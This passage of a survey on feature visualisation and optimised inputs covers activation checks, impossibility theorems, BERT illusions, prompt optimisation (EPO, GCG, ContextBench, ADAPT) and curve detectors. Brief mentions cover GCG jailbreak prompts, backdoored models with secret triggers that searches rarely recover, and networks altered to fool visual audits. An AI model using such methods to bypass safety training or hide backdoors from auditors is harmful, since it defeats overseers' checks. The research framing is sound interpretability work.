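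These results are less impressive than they sound, because the method is designed to do well on such a check. The penalty keeps the new image's activations close to a photograph's, and an unaltered photograph would pass without explaining anything. But the penalty applies to only one layer, so agreement at other layers is still informative. The paper also found that the images could score well without staying close to their own starting photographs, since they could use combinations of activations that occur in other photographs.

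An image can look natural and still mislead. In one of the paper's examples, the researchers started from a photograph of an iguana and raised the score for "school bus", one of the classes that the photograph inhibited most. The photograph changed substantially, and a viewer might think that the network had found something bus-like in the iguana. The researchers therefore recommend covering the result with an attribution map, scaled across many images, to hide changes where the original photograph did not activate the unit. The picture then depends on the accuracy of the attribution map.

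They also tested whether the images help people predict a unit's response to photographs similar to the one explained. Participants chose correctly in 58.4 per cent of trials with the new images, 55.9 per cent with top examples and 50.3 per cent with no explanation. The paper reports a significant advantage for its method (p = 0.021), but each figure has a standard error of about five percentage points, which is hard to reconcile with that result. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that passing the check makes pictures more useful.

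Görgün and colleagues do not report the check for VITAL. Their method matches the activations that reference photographs produce, which should raise its score, but it ignores their positions, which might still lower the score. As with Feature Accentuation, a high score would partly reflect what the method optimises.

### Predicting a unit from its extremes

The theorems in *Don't trust your eyes* concern a more basic limit, which would remain even if an optimised image looked exactly like a photograph. Suppose a unit takes one number, x, between 0 and 1, and we know that its activation is lowest at x = 0, where it is 0, and highest at x = 1, where it is 1. The unit might compute x or x¹⁰, and optimisation gives the same result for both. Yet at x = 0.7 the first function gives an activation of 0.7 and the second gives about 0.03. The first is above half its maximum for every input over 0.5,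 but the second only for inputs over about 0.93.

In general, let f be a unit whose inputs are images with every value between 0 and 1. Perfect optimisation in both directions would yield four pieces of information:

Φ(f) = (x_min, x_max, f_min, f_max)

These are the images that activate the unit least and most, and the activations they produce. A viewer has some way of turning this information into predictions, whether by calculation or by judgement. Geirhos and colleagues call it a decoder, D, and place no restrictions on it. The decoder's prediction for image x is D(Φ(f))(x), and its error is the largest gap over all images:

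error = max over x of |f(x) − D(Φ(f))(x)|

One decoder works equally well for every unit. It always predicts the halfway value, (f_min + f_max) / 2, without using what the images show, so its error is at most half the range, (f_max − f_min) / 2.

The first main theorem states that no decoder can guarantee a smaller error. For any decoder D and any unit f in a given class of functions, the same class contains a unit f′ such that

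Φ(f′) = Φ(f) and the error for f′ is at least (f_max − f_min) / 2

The second theorem concerns the easier task of predicting only whether an activation is closer to the unit's maximum or its minimum. Let m be the value halfway between them. For any decoder and any non-constant f, there is again a unit f′ with the same extremes, and an image x for which the decoder puts f′(x) on the wrong side of m.

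The proof needs only two simple functions. In the one-number case, they are

f₁(x) = 2 · max(0, x − 0.5)

f₂(x) = 1 − 2 · max(0, 0.5 − x)

Both functions have a minimum of 0 at x = 0 and a maximum of 1 at x = 1. The first stays at 0 until x = 0.5 and then climbs to 1. The second climbs to 1 by x = 0.5 and stays there. At x = 0.5 the first gives 0 and the second gives 1, so any single prediction is wrong by at least 0.5, and on the wrong side of the midpoint, for one of them. Each function needs only one ReLU, so the counterexample still holds if the claim is restricted to neural networks.

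The table shows which kinds of prior knowledge would make prediction from the extremes reliable.

| What the viewer knows about the unit | Exact activation? | Activation within a chosen error? | Closer to maximum or minimum? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | No | No |
| It is a neural network | No | No | No |
| It is a network trained to minimise average error | No | No | No |
| It has a known limit on steepness | No | No | Only if the limit is low |
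| It consists of linear pieces | No | No | No |
| It only rises, or only falls, as inputs rise | No | No | No |
| It is convex (it never bends downwards) | No | No | No |
| It is a weighted sum of several inputs, plus a constant | No | No | No |
| It is a weighted sum of one input, plus a constant | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| It is constant | Yes | Yes | Yes |

For convex units, Geirhos and colleagues prove that the minimum error is smaller, at a quarter of the range. The limit in the steepness row restricts how quickly the activation can change with the input. If the activation in the one-number case can rise by at most 1.1 for each unit of x, its value at 0.7 must lie between 0.67 and 0.77, and x¹⁰ is no longer possible. With a limit of 2, both f₁ and f₂ are possible and the information is again useless.

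The row on weighted sums is consistent with an earlier example, in which the optimised image revealed the exact weights of the unit 3a + 4b, because the two place different limits on the input. The example limited the input's length to at most 1, whereas the theorem limits each value separately to between 0 and 1. Under the theorem's limits, the highest activation of 3a + 4b is 7, at (1, 1), and the lowest is 0, at (0, 0). The unit 6a + b has the same extremes, so they can't distinguish the two units, even though at (1, 0) the first gives 3 and the second gives 6. Geirhos and colleagues note that a regulariser could restore reliable prediction for weighted sums. So for this simple kind of unit, a constraint on the image can make the result more informative as well as easier to read.

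### What the theorems leave open

A "no" in the table is a worst-case result. For nearly every unit of that kind, with more exceptions among weighted sums, there is another unit with the same extremes for which the viewer's predictions fail. The result does not show that training is likely to produce that other unit. Geirhos and colleagues reply that their counterexamples are simple functions that a network could easily learn, but they leave open how often this happens.

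Human performance gives some reason to think that trained networks are easier to understand from optimised images than the worst case. In the two-photograph experiments, people who saw optimised images did better than chance. Geirhos and colleagues see no contradiction, because a person's way of reading pictures may work for some units only by failing on others. This is mathematically correct, but training may seldom produce the units on which people would fail. However, the experiments used easy pairs of photographs, so they don't establish how well people would do on arbitrary images.

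The team also tested whether units that behave more linearly are easier to understand. For 84 units of InceptionV1, they started gradient ascent from each unit's 20 top photographs and measured how much the gradient's direction changed between steps. A linear unit's gradient would not change direction. Units whose gradients turned less at the start tended to be easier for people to interpret, with a correlation of −0.36 between turning and human scores. But human scores were not significantly correlated with how far the whole path strayed from a straight line (a correlation of 0.02). The team treats this as preliminary evidence for making networks more linear.

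The theory still applies when top examples replace the optimised image. Top examples pass the activation check automatically because they are photographs, but two simple functions can share their ten highest points and differ greatly even close to them. With either method, the viewer learns something about the function's peaks and must guess how it behaves elsewhere.

Geirhos and colleagues suggest two ways forward: place stronger assumptions on the network, or abandon the search for a maximum. Zhou and colleagues take the second course by describing how a unit would change the mixture of natural images. Their rule, q(x) = p(x) · exp(βs(x)) / Z, can be rearranged to give

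s(x) = (log(q(x) / p(x)) + log Z) / β

Anyone who knew both distributions exactly, along with β and Z, could therefore calculate the unit's activation for every natural image. The theorems do not apply here, because the distribution contains far more information than the two extremes. A viewer who sees a handful of approximate samples has much less information, but the samples can include images that activate the unit moderately.

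### A noise detector whose best image is grey

The theorems show that different units can share a peak. A related problem is that a unit's peak may look nothing like the inputs it usually responds to. Leavitt and Morcos illustrate this in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) with an example from Ferenc Huszár's 2017 blog post *Gaussian Distributions are Soap Bubbles*.

Take again the noise images whose values vary independently around mid-grey, following a bell curve. Let zᵢ be the distance of value i from grey, in standard deviations. A unit that scores how likely an image is as noise of this kind could compute the logarithm of its probability density, which is, apart from a constant,

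s = −½(z₁² + z₂² + … + zₙ²)

The score is highest when every zᵢ is zero, so the optimised image is a flat grey square. For an image of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours, n is 150,528. Each zᵢ² averages 1 in real noise, so the sum is close to 150,528, and the image's distance from grey is close to √150,528, or about 388 standard deviations. Nearly every noise image lies between 385 and 391 standard deviations from grey, so in practice the unit would never receive anything like its optimum.

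The reason is that there are vastly more images far from grey than near it. Huszár compares this to a soap bubble, whose material is all in the skin and none at the centre. The effect is much weaker in few dimensions, so drawings of bell curves give people the wrong intuition about images.

Huszár applied the example to a comparison in *Feature Visualization* between top photographs and optimised images. He warned that a difference between them does not show that the unit detects something other than what the photographs suggest, because the input at the peak of a unit's response can look different from a typical input even when the unit detects exactly what it seems to. He considered the diagnostic value of these pictures limited.

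The example shows that this can happen, but not that it is common. It also depends on what one means by a noise detector. Huszár's unit responds more to grey than to noise, so its optimised image is correctly grey. A unit trained to separate noise from smooth images would have to respond more to noise, and its optimised image would not be grey. Huszár's unit misleads viewers who assume that the input with the strongest response is the most typical example of what the unit detects.

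### Exploration and confirmation

Geirhos and colleagues still recommend optimised images for exploratory work, where a picture suggests what a unit might do, but advise against them for confirmatory work, where a picture serves as evidence of what the unit does. They also recommend viewing the images alongside other evidence, including photographs from a dataset, and running their check on new methods.

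Geirhos and colleagues showed that someone can alter a network so that its optimised images change while its behaviour on photographs stays practically the same. They therefore consider the images unreliable for an audit by someone who did not train the network, such as a regulator.

Leavitt and Morcos had argued in 2020 that researchers too often stop at exploration. They name three assumptions that pictures of single neurons encourage: that the picture represents the neuron's behaviour, that the neuron handles a distinct part of the task, and that its behaviour represents the whole network's. Even a perfectly accurate picture supports only the first. Their earlier experiments cast doubt on the second. When they trained networks with a penalty on neurons that respond mainly to particular classes, the networks performed about as well as those trained without it, and sometimes better. A neuron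 that responds mainly to one class may therefore be unnecessary for recognising that class.

They describe how to turn an impression into a testable claim. "If curves matter, we should find neurons that respond to curves" is a weak hypothesis, because such neurons could exist without affecting the output. A better one predicts that switching off the curve neurons will reduce accuracy on round objects, and that the drop will be larger for neurons that respond more selectively to curves. It should also be tested against an alternative, such as the hypothesis that the network represents curves in directions spread over many neurons. If that alternative is right, switching off such a direction should reduce accuracy more than switching off single neurons.

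The researchers who pasted a baseball onto a photograph of a whale also tested their impression. Their result rests on how the network classified the altered photograph, so neither the theorems nor a low score on the activation check weakens it. Both do weaken the evidence for any label based on an optimised image alone.

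## Optimised prompts and top examples in language models

Gradient ascent changes an image a little at a time, for example by making a pixel slightly greener. A language model's input is a sequence of tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. No token is halfway between "cat" and "dog", so gradient ascent cannot change a prompt in the same gradual way.

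### Why a prompt cannot change gradually

A language model converts each token into a list of numbers, its embedding, and computes everything else from these. Gradients with respect to the embeddings exist, but following them leads to embeddings that belong to no token. Suppose a unit's activation for a one-word prompt is a × b, where (a, b) is the word's embedding, and the vocabulary has three words:

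| Word | Embedding | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| cat | (2, 1) | 2 |
| dog | (3, 2) | 6 |
| tax | (1, 3) | 3 |

The gradient at "cat" is (1, 2), so a step of one tenth of the gradient moves us to (2.1, 1.2). The nearest word is still "cat", so rounding to the nearest word after every step would return us to "cat" each time. If we round only at the end, the ascent may have reached (10, 10), where the activation is 100. The nearest word to that point is "dog", where the activation is 6.

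Bäuerle and Wexler (2020), in *What does BERT dream of?*, tried to adapt feature visualisation to BERT, a 2018 Google language model, but had less success than they had hoped. Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018), in *Interpretable Textual Neuron Representations for NLP*, had more success with smaller models. They used Gumbel softmax, which lets each position hold a mixture of tokens during optimisation and pushes the mixture towards a single token. The resulting short phrases activated neurons more strongly than phrases found by a simple search of a text collection.

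Searching a text collection for top examples avoids the problem, and it became the usual way to study units in language models. However, the results can depend heavily on the collection.

### A neuron that changes meaning with the dataset

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) looked for the sentences that most activate neurons in BERT's final layer. For neuron 221, the top sentences from a collection of Quora questions were about the meaning of particular songs, including ones by Eric Clapton and Johnny Cash. From these sentences alone, a reader would probably conclude that the neuron detects song titles. The team then ran other text through the same model.

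| Dataset | Sentences | Top sentences for neuron 221 |
|---|---|---|
| Questions from Quora | 164,246 | Ask about the meaning of a song |
| Wikipedia passages for question answering | 58,645 | Begin with a date and describe an event |
| Online novels | 198,085 | A character takes an object out of a pocket, coat or briefcase |

To find out how common this is, they added a fourth dataset of 203,736 items from Wikipedia and had people annotate the top sentences of other units. BERT places a special token at the start of each input, and the team used the 768 activations at that token to represent the whole sentence. They took the ten top sentences for randomly chosen neurons and for random directions, and mixed these sets with sets of ten random sentences. Two annotators looked in each set for a pattern shared by at least three sentences, such as a topic, a phrase or a similar length. The annotators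 knew which dataset the sentences came from, but not whether a set contained top examples or random sentences.

| Sentences shown | Sets | Both found a pattern | Neither did | They disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top ten for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 12% | 8% |
| Top ten for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 0% | 18% |
| Ten random sentences | 29 | 14% | 48% | 38% |

The patterns among top sentences were therefore mostly real properties of those sentences. But random directions produced them as often as neurons did. In InceptionV1, random directions had seemed meaningful less often than neurons. The patterns also changed with the dataset, and the team counted an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across the four datasets. So a clear theme among a neuron's top examples from one dataset is weak evidence that the neuron represents that theme.

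### Why the patterns changed

Bolukbasi and colleagues think part of the reason is that each dataset covers a narrow part of the language. A linear classifier could usually identify a sentence's dataset from its activations. A neuron's top Quora sentences are the most extreme ones in the region of activation space that Quora occupies, and may have little in common with its top sentences from another dataset. The neuron may respond just as strongly to both kinds. When the team compared a neuron's ten top activations in one dataset with those in another, the two ranges overlapped in 38 per cent of cases.

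This explains why patterns differ between datasets, but not why they exist. BERT gives similar activations to sentences on similar subjects, so the sentences furthest along any direction often come from the same neighbourhood and can share a subject unrelated to the direction. To test this, the team compared how similar a direction's top sentences were to one another with how similar each was to its nearest neighbours in the full 768-dimensional space. On a scale from 0 to 1, the overlap between the two sets of similarities averaged 0.026 for directions with a recognisable pattern and 0.010 for those without (p = 0.0004). Both values are low. The result is good evidence that neighbourhoods contribute to the patterns, but weaker evidence for the team's conclusion that they are the main source.

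The annotators also differed in how many patterns they found, with one recording 0.56 per set and another 1.6. Unusual sentences added to the confusion in the Quora data, where the 1 per cent of questions furthest from the rest filled 48 per cent of top-ten places. One question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was a top example for 56 neurons. Questions about songs and quotations were prominent among these outliers, so neuron 221 may have seemed to respond to songs partly because such questions are unusual. However, removing the outliers did not eliminate the illusion.

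The team also looked for concepts that a neuron tracks in all kinds of text. They sorted each dataset's sentences into five equal groups by a neuron's activation and counted how often each of 915 common tokens appeared in each group. By chance, the counts would rise or fall steadily across the five groups for 2/5!, or 1.7 per cent, of neuron-token pairs. In a single dataset, 23 to 30 per cent of pairs did so. In all four datasets, 1.6 per cent changed steadily in the same direction, compared with about 0.06 per cent expected from the separate rates if the datasets were independent. Some neurons therefore seem to have a meaning that holds across datasets, while many others have one only within a particular dataset.

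These results come from one model and mainly from its final layer, although informal checks of two earlier layers suggested the same. Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing every interpretation on several datasets. The human tests with top example images could not reveal this problem, because both the examples and the questions came from ImageNet.

### Evolutionary Prompt Optimization

Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent Dreaming for Language Models*, found a way to optimise prompts without leaving the vocabulary. Their algorithm, Evolutionary Prompt Optimization (EPO), replaces one token at a time and looks for prompts with a high value of

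L(t) = f(t) − λ · H(t)

where t is the prompt, f(t) the unit's activation, and H(t) the prompt's average cross-entropy. A token's cross-entropy is −log p, where p is the probability that a language model gives it after the preceding tokens. A token with a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the total and one with a probability of 0.001 adds 6.9, so fluent text has a low average. The weight λ sets how much fluency counts.

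The gradient still helps to choose replacements. Multiplying it by the difference between two embeddings gives an estimate of what a swap would do. In the three-word example, replacing "cat" with "dog" changes the embedding by (1, 1), for an estimated gain of 1 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 3. Replacing it with "tax" changes the embedding by (−1, 2), and the estimate is again 3. The real gains are 4 and 1. EPO therefore uses the estimates only to make a shortlist, and then runs the model to measure each candidate. With the published settings, it works as follows:

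1. Start with eight prompts of 12 random tokens, and choose eight values of λ between 0.1 and 10.
2. At every position in each prompt, use the gradient to shortlist 512 replacement tokens.
3. Make 32 copies of each prompt, replacing one token in each copy with one from the shortlist.
4. Run all 256 copies through the model and, for each λ, keep the copy with the highest L.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for 300 rounds. Every 30 rounds, keep only one prompt and rebuild the population from it, to help the search escape from dead ends.

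The method produces prompts with a range of trade-offs between fluency and activation. For one neuron, a fairly fluent prompt had an activation of 7.34 and a cross-entropy of 3.48, while a stranger one had an activation of 10.13 and a cross-entropy of 7.68. Subtracting λ times the cross-entropy from the activation gives scores of 6.99 and 9.36 when λ is 0.1, so the stranger prompt scores higher. When λ is 1, the scores are 3.86 and 2.45, and the fluent prompt scores higher. Thompson and colleagues did not want to fix λ in advance because the best value differs from unit to unit. A researcher can look at the whole range afterwards.

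With a single prompt and λ set to zero, EPO becomes Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which Andy Zou and colleagues developed in 2023 to find prompts that get around a chatbot's safety training.

### The "example" neuron

Thompson and colleagues applied EPO to Pythia-12B, an open language model with 12 billion parameters. They studied neuron 5 in layer 10 most closely. They ran EPO 60 times and compared the resulting prompts with the neuron's 64 top examples from 500 million tokens of the Pile, a large text collection. The neuron's activation rises above about 5 almost only on phrases that introduce an example.

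| Source | Text that triggers the neuron | Cross-entropy | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top examples from the Pile | Ordinary phrases such as "for example" and "i.e." | About 4 | 1 to 1.5 below optimised prompts of similar fluency |
| EPO, ordinary phrase | "… a specific frequency, so for example" | 3.48 | 7.34 |
| EPO, misspelling | "… Correspond with Source (For exampl," | 6.85 | 8.06 |
| EPO, combined phrases | "… any percentage omissions, example f.ie." | 8.02 | 7.43 |
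| EPO, combined phrases | "… link to a topic, for EX'd example" | 7.25 | 8.85 |
| EPO, highest activation | "… Thedate*KKril%). example," | 8.16 | 10.16 |

The neuron also responds to "exmaple" and to the Spanish "ejemplo". In a summary of the paper on the forum LessWrong, the team notes that "example f.ie.", which the model has probably never seen in training, activates the neuron more than "i.e" or "f.ex." does. They suspect that the neuron detects several phrases and adds up the evidence. This is plausible, but the published prompts are not enough to confirm it. The prompt ending in "example f.ie." activates the neuron barely more than the ordinary "so for example" does, and the two highest activations come from prompts that end in a normal "example," and "(so for example". The rest of the prompt evidently matters too, so a proper test would change only the final phrase.

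A single run of EPO can also mislead. The highest activation in each of the 60 runs ranged from 2.4 to 10.2. Many unrelated prompts produce activations of up to 5, so someone who did only the weakest run might not have discovered that the neuron responds to examples. Another neuron, number 1000 in layer 3, was hard to interpret even at its highest activations, which came from words for components, numbered list items and the word "depending".

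EPO's advantage in activation also depends on allowing strange text. Thompson and colleagues chose 50 random directions in each of seven layers and compared EPO with a search through 100 million tokens of the Pile. With no limit on cross-entropy, EPO reached higher activations than the search. When they accepted only prompts with a cross-entropy below 6, roughly the upper limit for ordinary 12-token passages, the search found slightly higher activations than EPO.

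### From neurons to sparse autoencoder features

Since many neurons are polysemantic, Thompson and colleagues suggested applying EPO to sparse autoencoder features. Shabalin, Tan and colleagues (2024) did so for two small models, GPT-2 Small and Gemma 1 2B, in *Evolutionary Prompt Optimization for SAE Feature Visualization*. The prompts mostly matched the interpretations drawn from the top examples. ContextBench and ADAPT later compared several search methods.

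*ContextBench* (Graham, Stevinson and colleagues, 2025) contains 205 features from Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, which differ in how often they are active, how many different words activate them, and whether they respond to a single token or a whole passage. The goal is to produce fluent text that strongly activates a feature at one or more tokens. The paper also introduces two versions of EPO, because single swaps can miss improvements that require changing several words at once. EPO-Assist periodically asks GPT-4o to write new candidates based on the current prompts. EPO-Inpainting keeps the quarter of the tokens that activate the feature most, along with some random ones, and has a second language model fill in the rest.

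The detailed results cover 102 of the Gemma features and count only text with a cross-entropy between 3 and 9. The table shows how often each method found text that activated a feature more strongly than its top dataset examples did.

| Method | Share of features where it beat the top examples |
|---|---|
| EPO-Inpainting | 97% |
| EPO | 95% |
| EPO-Assist | 95% |
| GCG | 69% |
| GPT-4o, given the top examples and a description of the feature | 17% |

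The upper limit of 9 is high. A cross-entropy of 9 is equivalent to guessing each token from about 8,100 equally likely options, compared with about 400 for a cross-entropy of 6. Graham and colleagues chose the range to match text written by people, but Thompson and colleagues would have counted much of the text in that range as unusual. The two teams used different models and prompt lengths, so their limits are only roughly comparable.

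*ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2026) concentrates on activation. Its method first builds prompts by adding likely next words or inserting words in the middle, keeping the strongest prompts at each stage. It then improves them with two kinds of swap, one guided by gradients and the other by the language model's own predictions. It develops three groups of prompts separately for variety. In tests on 486 features from six layers of Gemma 2 2B, ADAPT reached a higher activation than GCG on 70.4 per cent of the features, than EPO on 78.6 per cent, and than BEAST, a gradient-free search, on 84.0 per cent. These figures do not show how often ADAPT beat the top examples.

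The two studies rank the older methods, EPO and GCG, differently. In ContextBench, EPO beat GCG on 92 per cent of the features that allowed a comparison, whereas in the ADAPT study GCG beat EPO on 63 per cent. Much of the difference probably comes from how each study compared the methods. ContextBench excludes unreadable text, which is most of what GCG produces. Cardoso and colleagues ignored fluency when scoring and let GCG improve six separate prompts, while EPO used the same effort on versions of a prompt that differed in fluency.

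Cardoso and colleagues also measured how well gradients predict good token swaps. Among the tokens GCG shortlisted, those with the best gradient estimates were only slightly more likely to improve the prompt than the others, although they produced a large share of the biggest gains. The results also depended on luck, as repeated GCG runs from the same prompt typically gave final activations that spanned a range equal to a fifth of the feature's top dataset activation.

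### Fluency in the role of the regulariser

A fluency score acts on prompts much as a regulariser acts on images. It keeps the search close to natural inputs, but it can also add things that the unit does not need. Shabalin and colleagues noticed that many prompts began with fragments such as "increa" and "secon". The fluency score, rather than the feature, favoured these fragments because the language model gave them a high probability at the very start of a text. The researchers removed them by placing a standard opening before each prompt.

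It can be hard to tell which words in an optimised prompt activate the feature and which the language model added because they fit. If a feature responds only to "meet" in the prompt "the committee will meet on Tuesday", the model may have added the committee and the day to make a plausible sentence. Replacing each word with others and measuring the activation can show which words matter. Thompson and colleagues did this for several prompts and coloured each token by how far a replacement could lower the activation.

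The starting text can also affect what an optimised prompt appears to mean. In *Bridging Mechanistic Interpretability and Prompt Engineering with Gradient Ascent*, Saini, Tang and Liu (2026) used EPO on three newer models to find prompts that reduce unwanted behaviour such as sycophancy. Prompts that began as random tokens tended to end up fragmented. Those that began with a phrase such as "Please answer honestly" were more fluent, but part of their meaning may be left over from that phrase. The prompts with the strongest effects were often fragmented, multilingual or incoherent.

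A low cross-entropy does not guarantee readable text either. In ContextBench, five people rated 80 passages from a separate story-editing task, and their ratings had a correlation of 0.94 with the fluency score. But very low cross-entropy often comes from repetition, because a repeated word is easy to predict. Shabalin and colleagues found that some of the strongest prompts for a feature that responds to "quite" consisted largely of that word, much as an image optimised for a whole channel fills up with copies of one pattern. They add that maximising fluency finds only the peaks of a language model's distribution, which need not resemble typical text.

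Without a regulariser, an optimised image is usually unrecognisable, but an unregularised prompt can still contain a recognisable trigger. Cardoso and colleagues had three people rate prompts for 60 features on a scale from 1 (no discernible pattern) to 5 (an obvious pattern that matches the top examples). Adding a fluency penalty to GCG did not significantly improve the ratings, and in a separate test heavier penalties lowered the activations. GCG prompts with higher activations tended to get better ratings, with a correlation of 0.645. A reader can apparently find the important word among nonsense, which is much harder with a pattern hidden in pixel noise.

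The ratings are only a limited measure of understanding, though. The raters saw an explanation of the feature and its top examples before judging the prompts, and one rater was an author of the study. The scale also reserves its highest score for prompts that match the top examples, so a prompt that revealed a kind of trigger missing from the dataset could receive at most a 4.

Researchers can also optimise for two features at once, as Olah and colleagues did with black-and-white images and mosaics. Adding the activations would reward a prompt equally for activations of 10 and 0 or 5 and 5. Shabalin and colleagues, and later Cardoso and colleagues, therefore used

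(a^0.1 + b^0.1)^10

which gives 10 in the first case and 5,120 in the second. For a feature about Marvel films and one about magnets, ADAPT produced a prompt containing "Stark magnet", after the character Tony Stark. The prompt is mostly nonsense, but the combination is easy to recognise.

### What the prompts found that top examples missed

In a few cases, optimised prompts have corrected or extended an interpretation based on top examples. Shabalin and colleagues had labelled one Gemma feature "something is prohibited", but the optimised prompts were mostly about meetings, and they concluded that their label was wrong. In ContextBench, the top examples for one feature suggested that it responds to recent celebrities, but optimised text that mentioned famous people from the past activated it more strongly. The EPO methods also found that another feature responds mostly to the number "1",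 while GPT-4o, which followed the feature's misleading published description, did not.

The activations measured on these prompts show that a feature responds to text outside its top examples, but not which part of the text caused the response or how the feature behaves in ordinary use. For the celebrity feature, one could write plain sentences about past and present celebrities that differ only in the name, and compare the activations.

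A search that finds nothing is even weaker evidence. ContextBench includes models trained to misbehave when a secret trigger appears in the prompt. EPO recovered a one-token password in 5.1 per cent of attempts and never recovered a longer one. Half of a two-token password has no effect on the output, so a search that changes one token at a time gets no sign that it is close. For a similar reason, a search can miss a feature that responds only to an exact phrase.

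The most direct way to check a feature's description is to write new text that fits it and see whether the feature activates. *SAEExplainer* (2026) does this for descriptions on Neuronpedia, a website that publishes top examples and automatic descriptions of features. Neuronpedia described one feature as web development instructions, but texts based on that description did not activate it at all, while texts about the programming language Dart activated it strongly. Another feature was described as third-person singular verbs, but it actually responded to the word "Hates" in film titles. These two cases were chosen to illustrate the strengths of the paper's own method, so they do not show how often published descriptions fail.

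The same check is useful for newer methods that generate descriptions without a search, such as the one in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026). But the check tests only what activates a feature. As *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) points out, a label that makes sense to people may still not capture the feature's role in the model's computation, and testing that role requires an intervention.

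## Curve detectors and brain areas: pictures tested against independent evidence

A label based on an optimised image is hard to check when nobody knows what the unit should detect. In two cases, researchers had independent evidence to compare it with. Some neurons in InceptionV1 seem to detect curves, and researchers could test this with curves they drew themselves and by tracing the neurons' connections to earlier and later layers. For a model that predicts human brain activity, researchers could compare the optimised images with what neuroscientists already knew about each brain area.

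### Ten neurons and seven kinds of evidence

Layer mixed3b of InceptionV1 contains ten neurons whose optimised images show a curve, each at a different angle. In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues report that these neurons respond to curved lines and boundaries with a radius of about 60 pixels. They give seven arguments that the neurons detect curves, each of which counts against a different rival explanation.

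| Evidence | Rival explanation it counts against |
|---|---|
| Optimised images | The neuron responds to something that often accompanies curves in photographs |
| Photographs from the dataset | The neuron responds to something else in ordinary use |
| Drawn curves | The neuron responds to a colour, a texture or any edge at the right angle |
| Rotated photographs | The ten neurons detect unrelated shapes |
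| Weights that build the neuron | The neuron has a second cause of activation that the test images missed |
| Use by later layers | The response to curves is a by-product that the network ignores |
| Hand-written replacement | The researchers' account of the mechanism leaves out something essential |

*Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) reports detailed results for the first four, mostly for neuron 379. The neuron's optimised images always showed curves, even with a diversity term. Many of the photographs that most strongly activate it show clocks, so those photographs alone could suggest that it detects clocks.

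An optimised image shows only the top of a neuron's activation range, and this neuron is active in just 11 per cent of cases. To study the rest of the range, Cammarata sorted more than 800 images by hand without seeing their activations, using the optimised image as the standard. A "curve" had a similar orientation to the one in the picture, an "imperfect curve" was too flat or slightly off-angle, and an "opposing curve" differed in orientation by more than 45 degrees. The remaining images had no curve. The sorting therefore tested a prediction drawn from the picture. The four groups had clearly different activations, with curves producing the highest values and opposing curves the most negative.

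But strong activations are rare, so the team also estimated how much each part of the range contributes to the neuron's average output. For example, a neuron that outputs 10 in 9 per cent of cases, 200 in 1 per cent and 0 otherwise has an average output of 0.9 + 2 = 2.9. The rare strong activations account for 69 per cent of that average. For neuron 379, curves and imperfect curves account for 55 per cent of the average output.

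The team attributes the rest to labelling errors and noisy images. After looking at hundreds of curves, Cammarata began to see afterimages and found faint curves hard to judge. To find curves missed in the sorting, the team made pictures of the previous layer's activity that had affected the neuron, and many of these showed faint curves. These pictures are weaker support than they seem, because the method weights each earlier neuron by its connection to neuron 379, and the strongest connections come from detectors of lines and simpler curves. The pictures would therefore probably contain pieces of curve for many images.

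Drawn curves gave the team more control. The best ones activated the neuron up to 24 standard deviations above its average for the dataset, and changing their colour made little difference. Drawn corners activated the neuron when one side lined up with part of its preferred curve, and more strongly when both sides did. Rounding off the corner raised the activation further. The neuron also responded partially to straight edges within a narrow range of angles, so its preference for curves is a matter of degree. Barely visible changes to a drawn curve could shift the activation by several standard deviations.

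When the team rotated photographs, each neuron's activation gradually fell as the next neuron's rose. This supports the idea that the neurons detect one shape at different angles. *Zoom In* describes them as covering every angle, but the measurements in *Curve Detectors* show two large gaps and some smaller ones. Other neurons, which respond to curves at two different angles, partly fill these gaps.

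Drawn shapes can also mislead when used alone. Neuron 406 in the next layer, mixed4a, seemed to detect upward-facing curves, with an unexplained response at two other angles. Photographs showed that it responds to the tops of cups and pans seen at an angle.

The last three arguments concern the network's weights. A 5-by-5 grid of weights connects each simpler curve detector in the previous layer to each detector in mixed3b. The positive weights in the grid form a curve when both detectors respond most strongly to the same orientation, and the weights along the curve are negative when they respond most strongly to opposite orientations. Olah and colleagues found no sign of a second cause of activation, but they do not understand the role of many smaller weights. Their grids also combine two steps of the calculation and leave out the ReLU between them. The curve detectors feed into detectors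 for circles, spirals and three-dimensional shapes in later layers.

In the final test in *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) set the weights of a new network by hand, following their account of the mechanism. Its curve neurons responded to drawn curves of a range of sizes and orientations much as the originals did. The new network handled varied colours and textures less well than InceptionV1. The mechanism is therefore enough to detect simple drawn curves, but it may not explain everything the neurons do with photographs.

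### What could have proved the label wrong

Leavitt and Morcos compare visualisation to a Rorschach test, in which people see what they already believe. They advise researchers to be more sceptical of a picture the more intuitive it feels, and to turn their impression of it into a falsifiable hypothesis. The claim they rank lowest is that neurons selective for particular features are the "foundation" of a network's function. No experiment could refute this, because "foundation" has no definite meaning.

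Experiments could have refuted the claim that the ten neurons detect curves. Cammarata might have found that something other than curves caused the moderate activations, corners might have activated the neurons as strongly as curves did, or the hand-built network might have failed. Olah and colleagues propose that anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict the effect of changing its weights.

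The evidence is weaker on whether the network needs its curve neurons, which Leavitt and Morcos would test by switching them off. The neurons' connections to circle detectors show that later layers receive information about curves, but not that the network would misclassify round objects without it. Leavitt and Morcos cite a neuron in a language model that tracked whether a text was positive or negative. When other researchers switched it off, the model's ability to detect sentiment hardly changed. The same could be true of a curve neuron if other units carry similar information.

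Switching neurons off would not fully settle the matter either, because the rest of a trained network has learned to work with them present, as Leavitt and Morcos point out. A drop in accuracy would therefore not show that a network trained without them would do worse.

### How typical curve detectors are

Curve neurons are unusually convenient to study because curves are easy to draw, the neurons are only a few layers from the input, and neuroscientists had already studied curve detection in animals. Even so, Cammarata and colleagues spent months on them after expecting to need a week. They argue that most neurons don't require so much work, because they had understood the basics of the curve neurons at first glance, but this one case doesn't show how often first impressions are correct.

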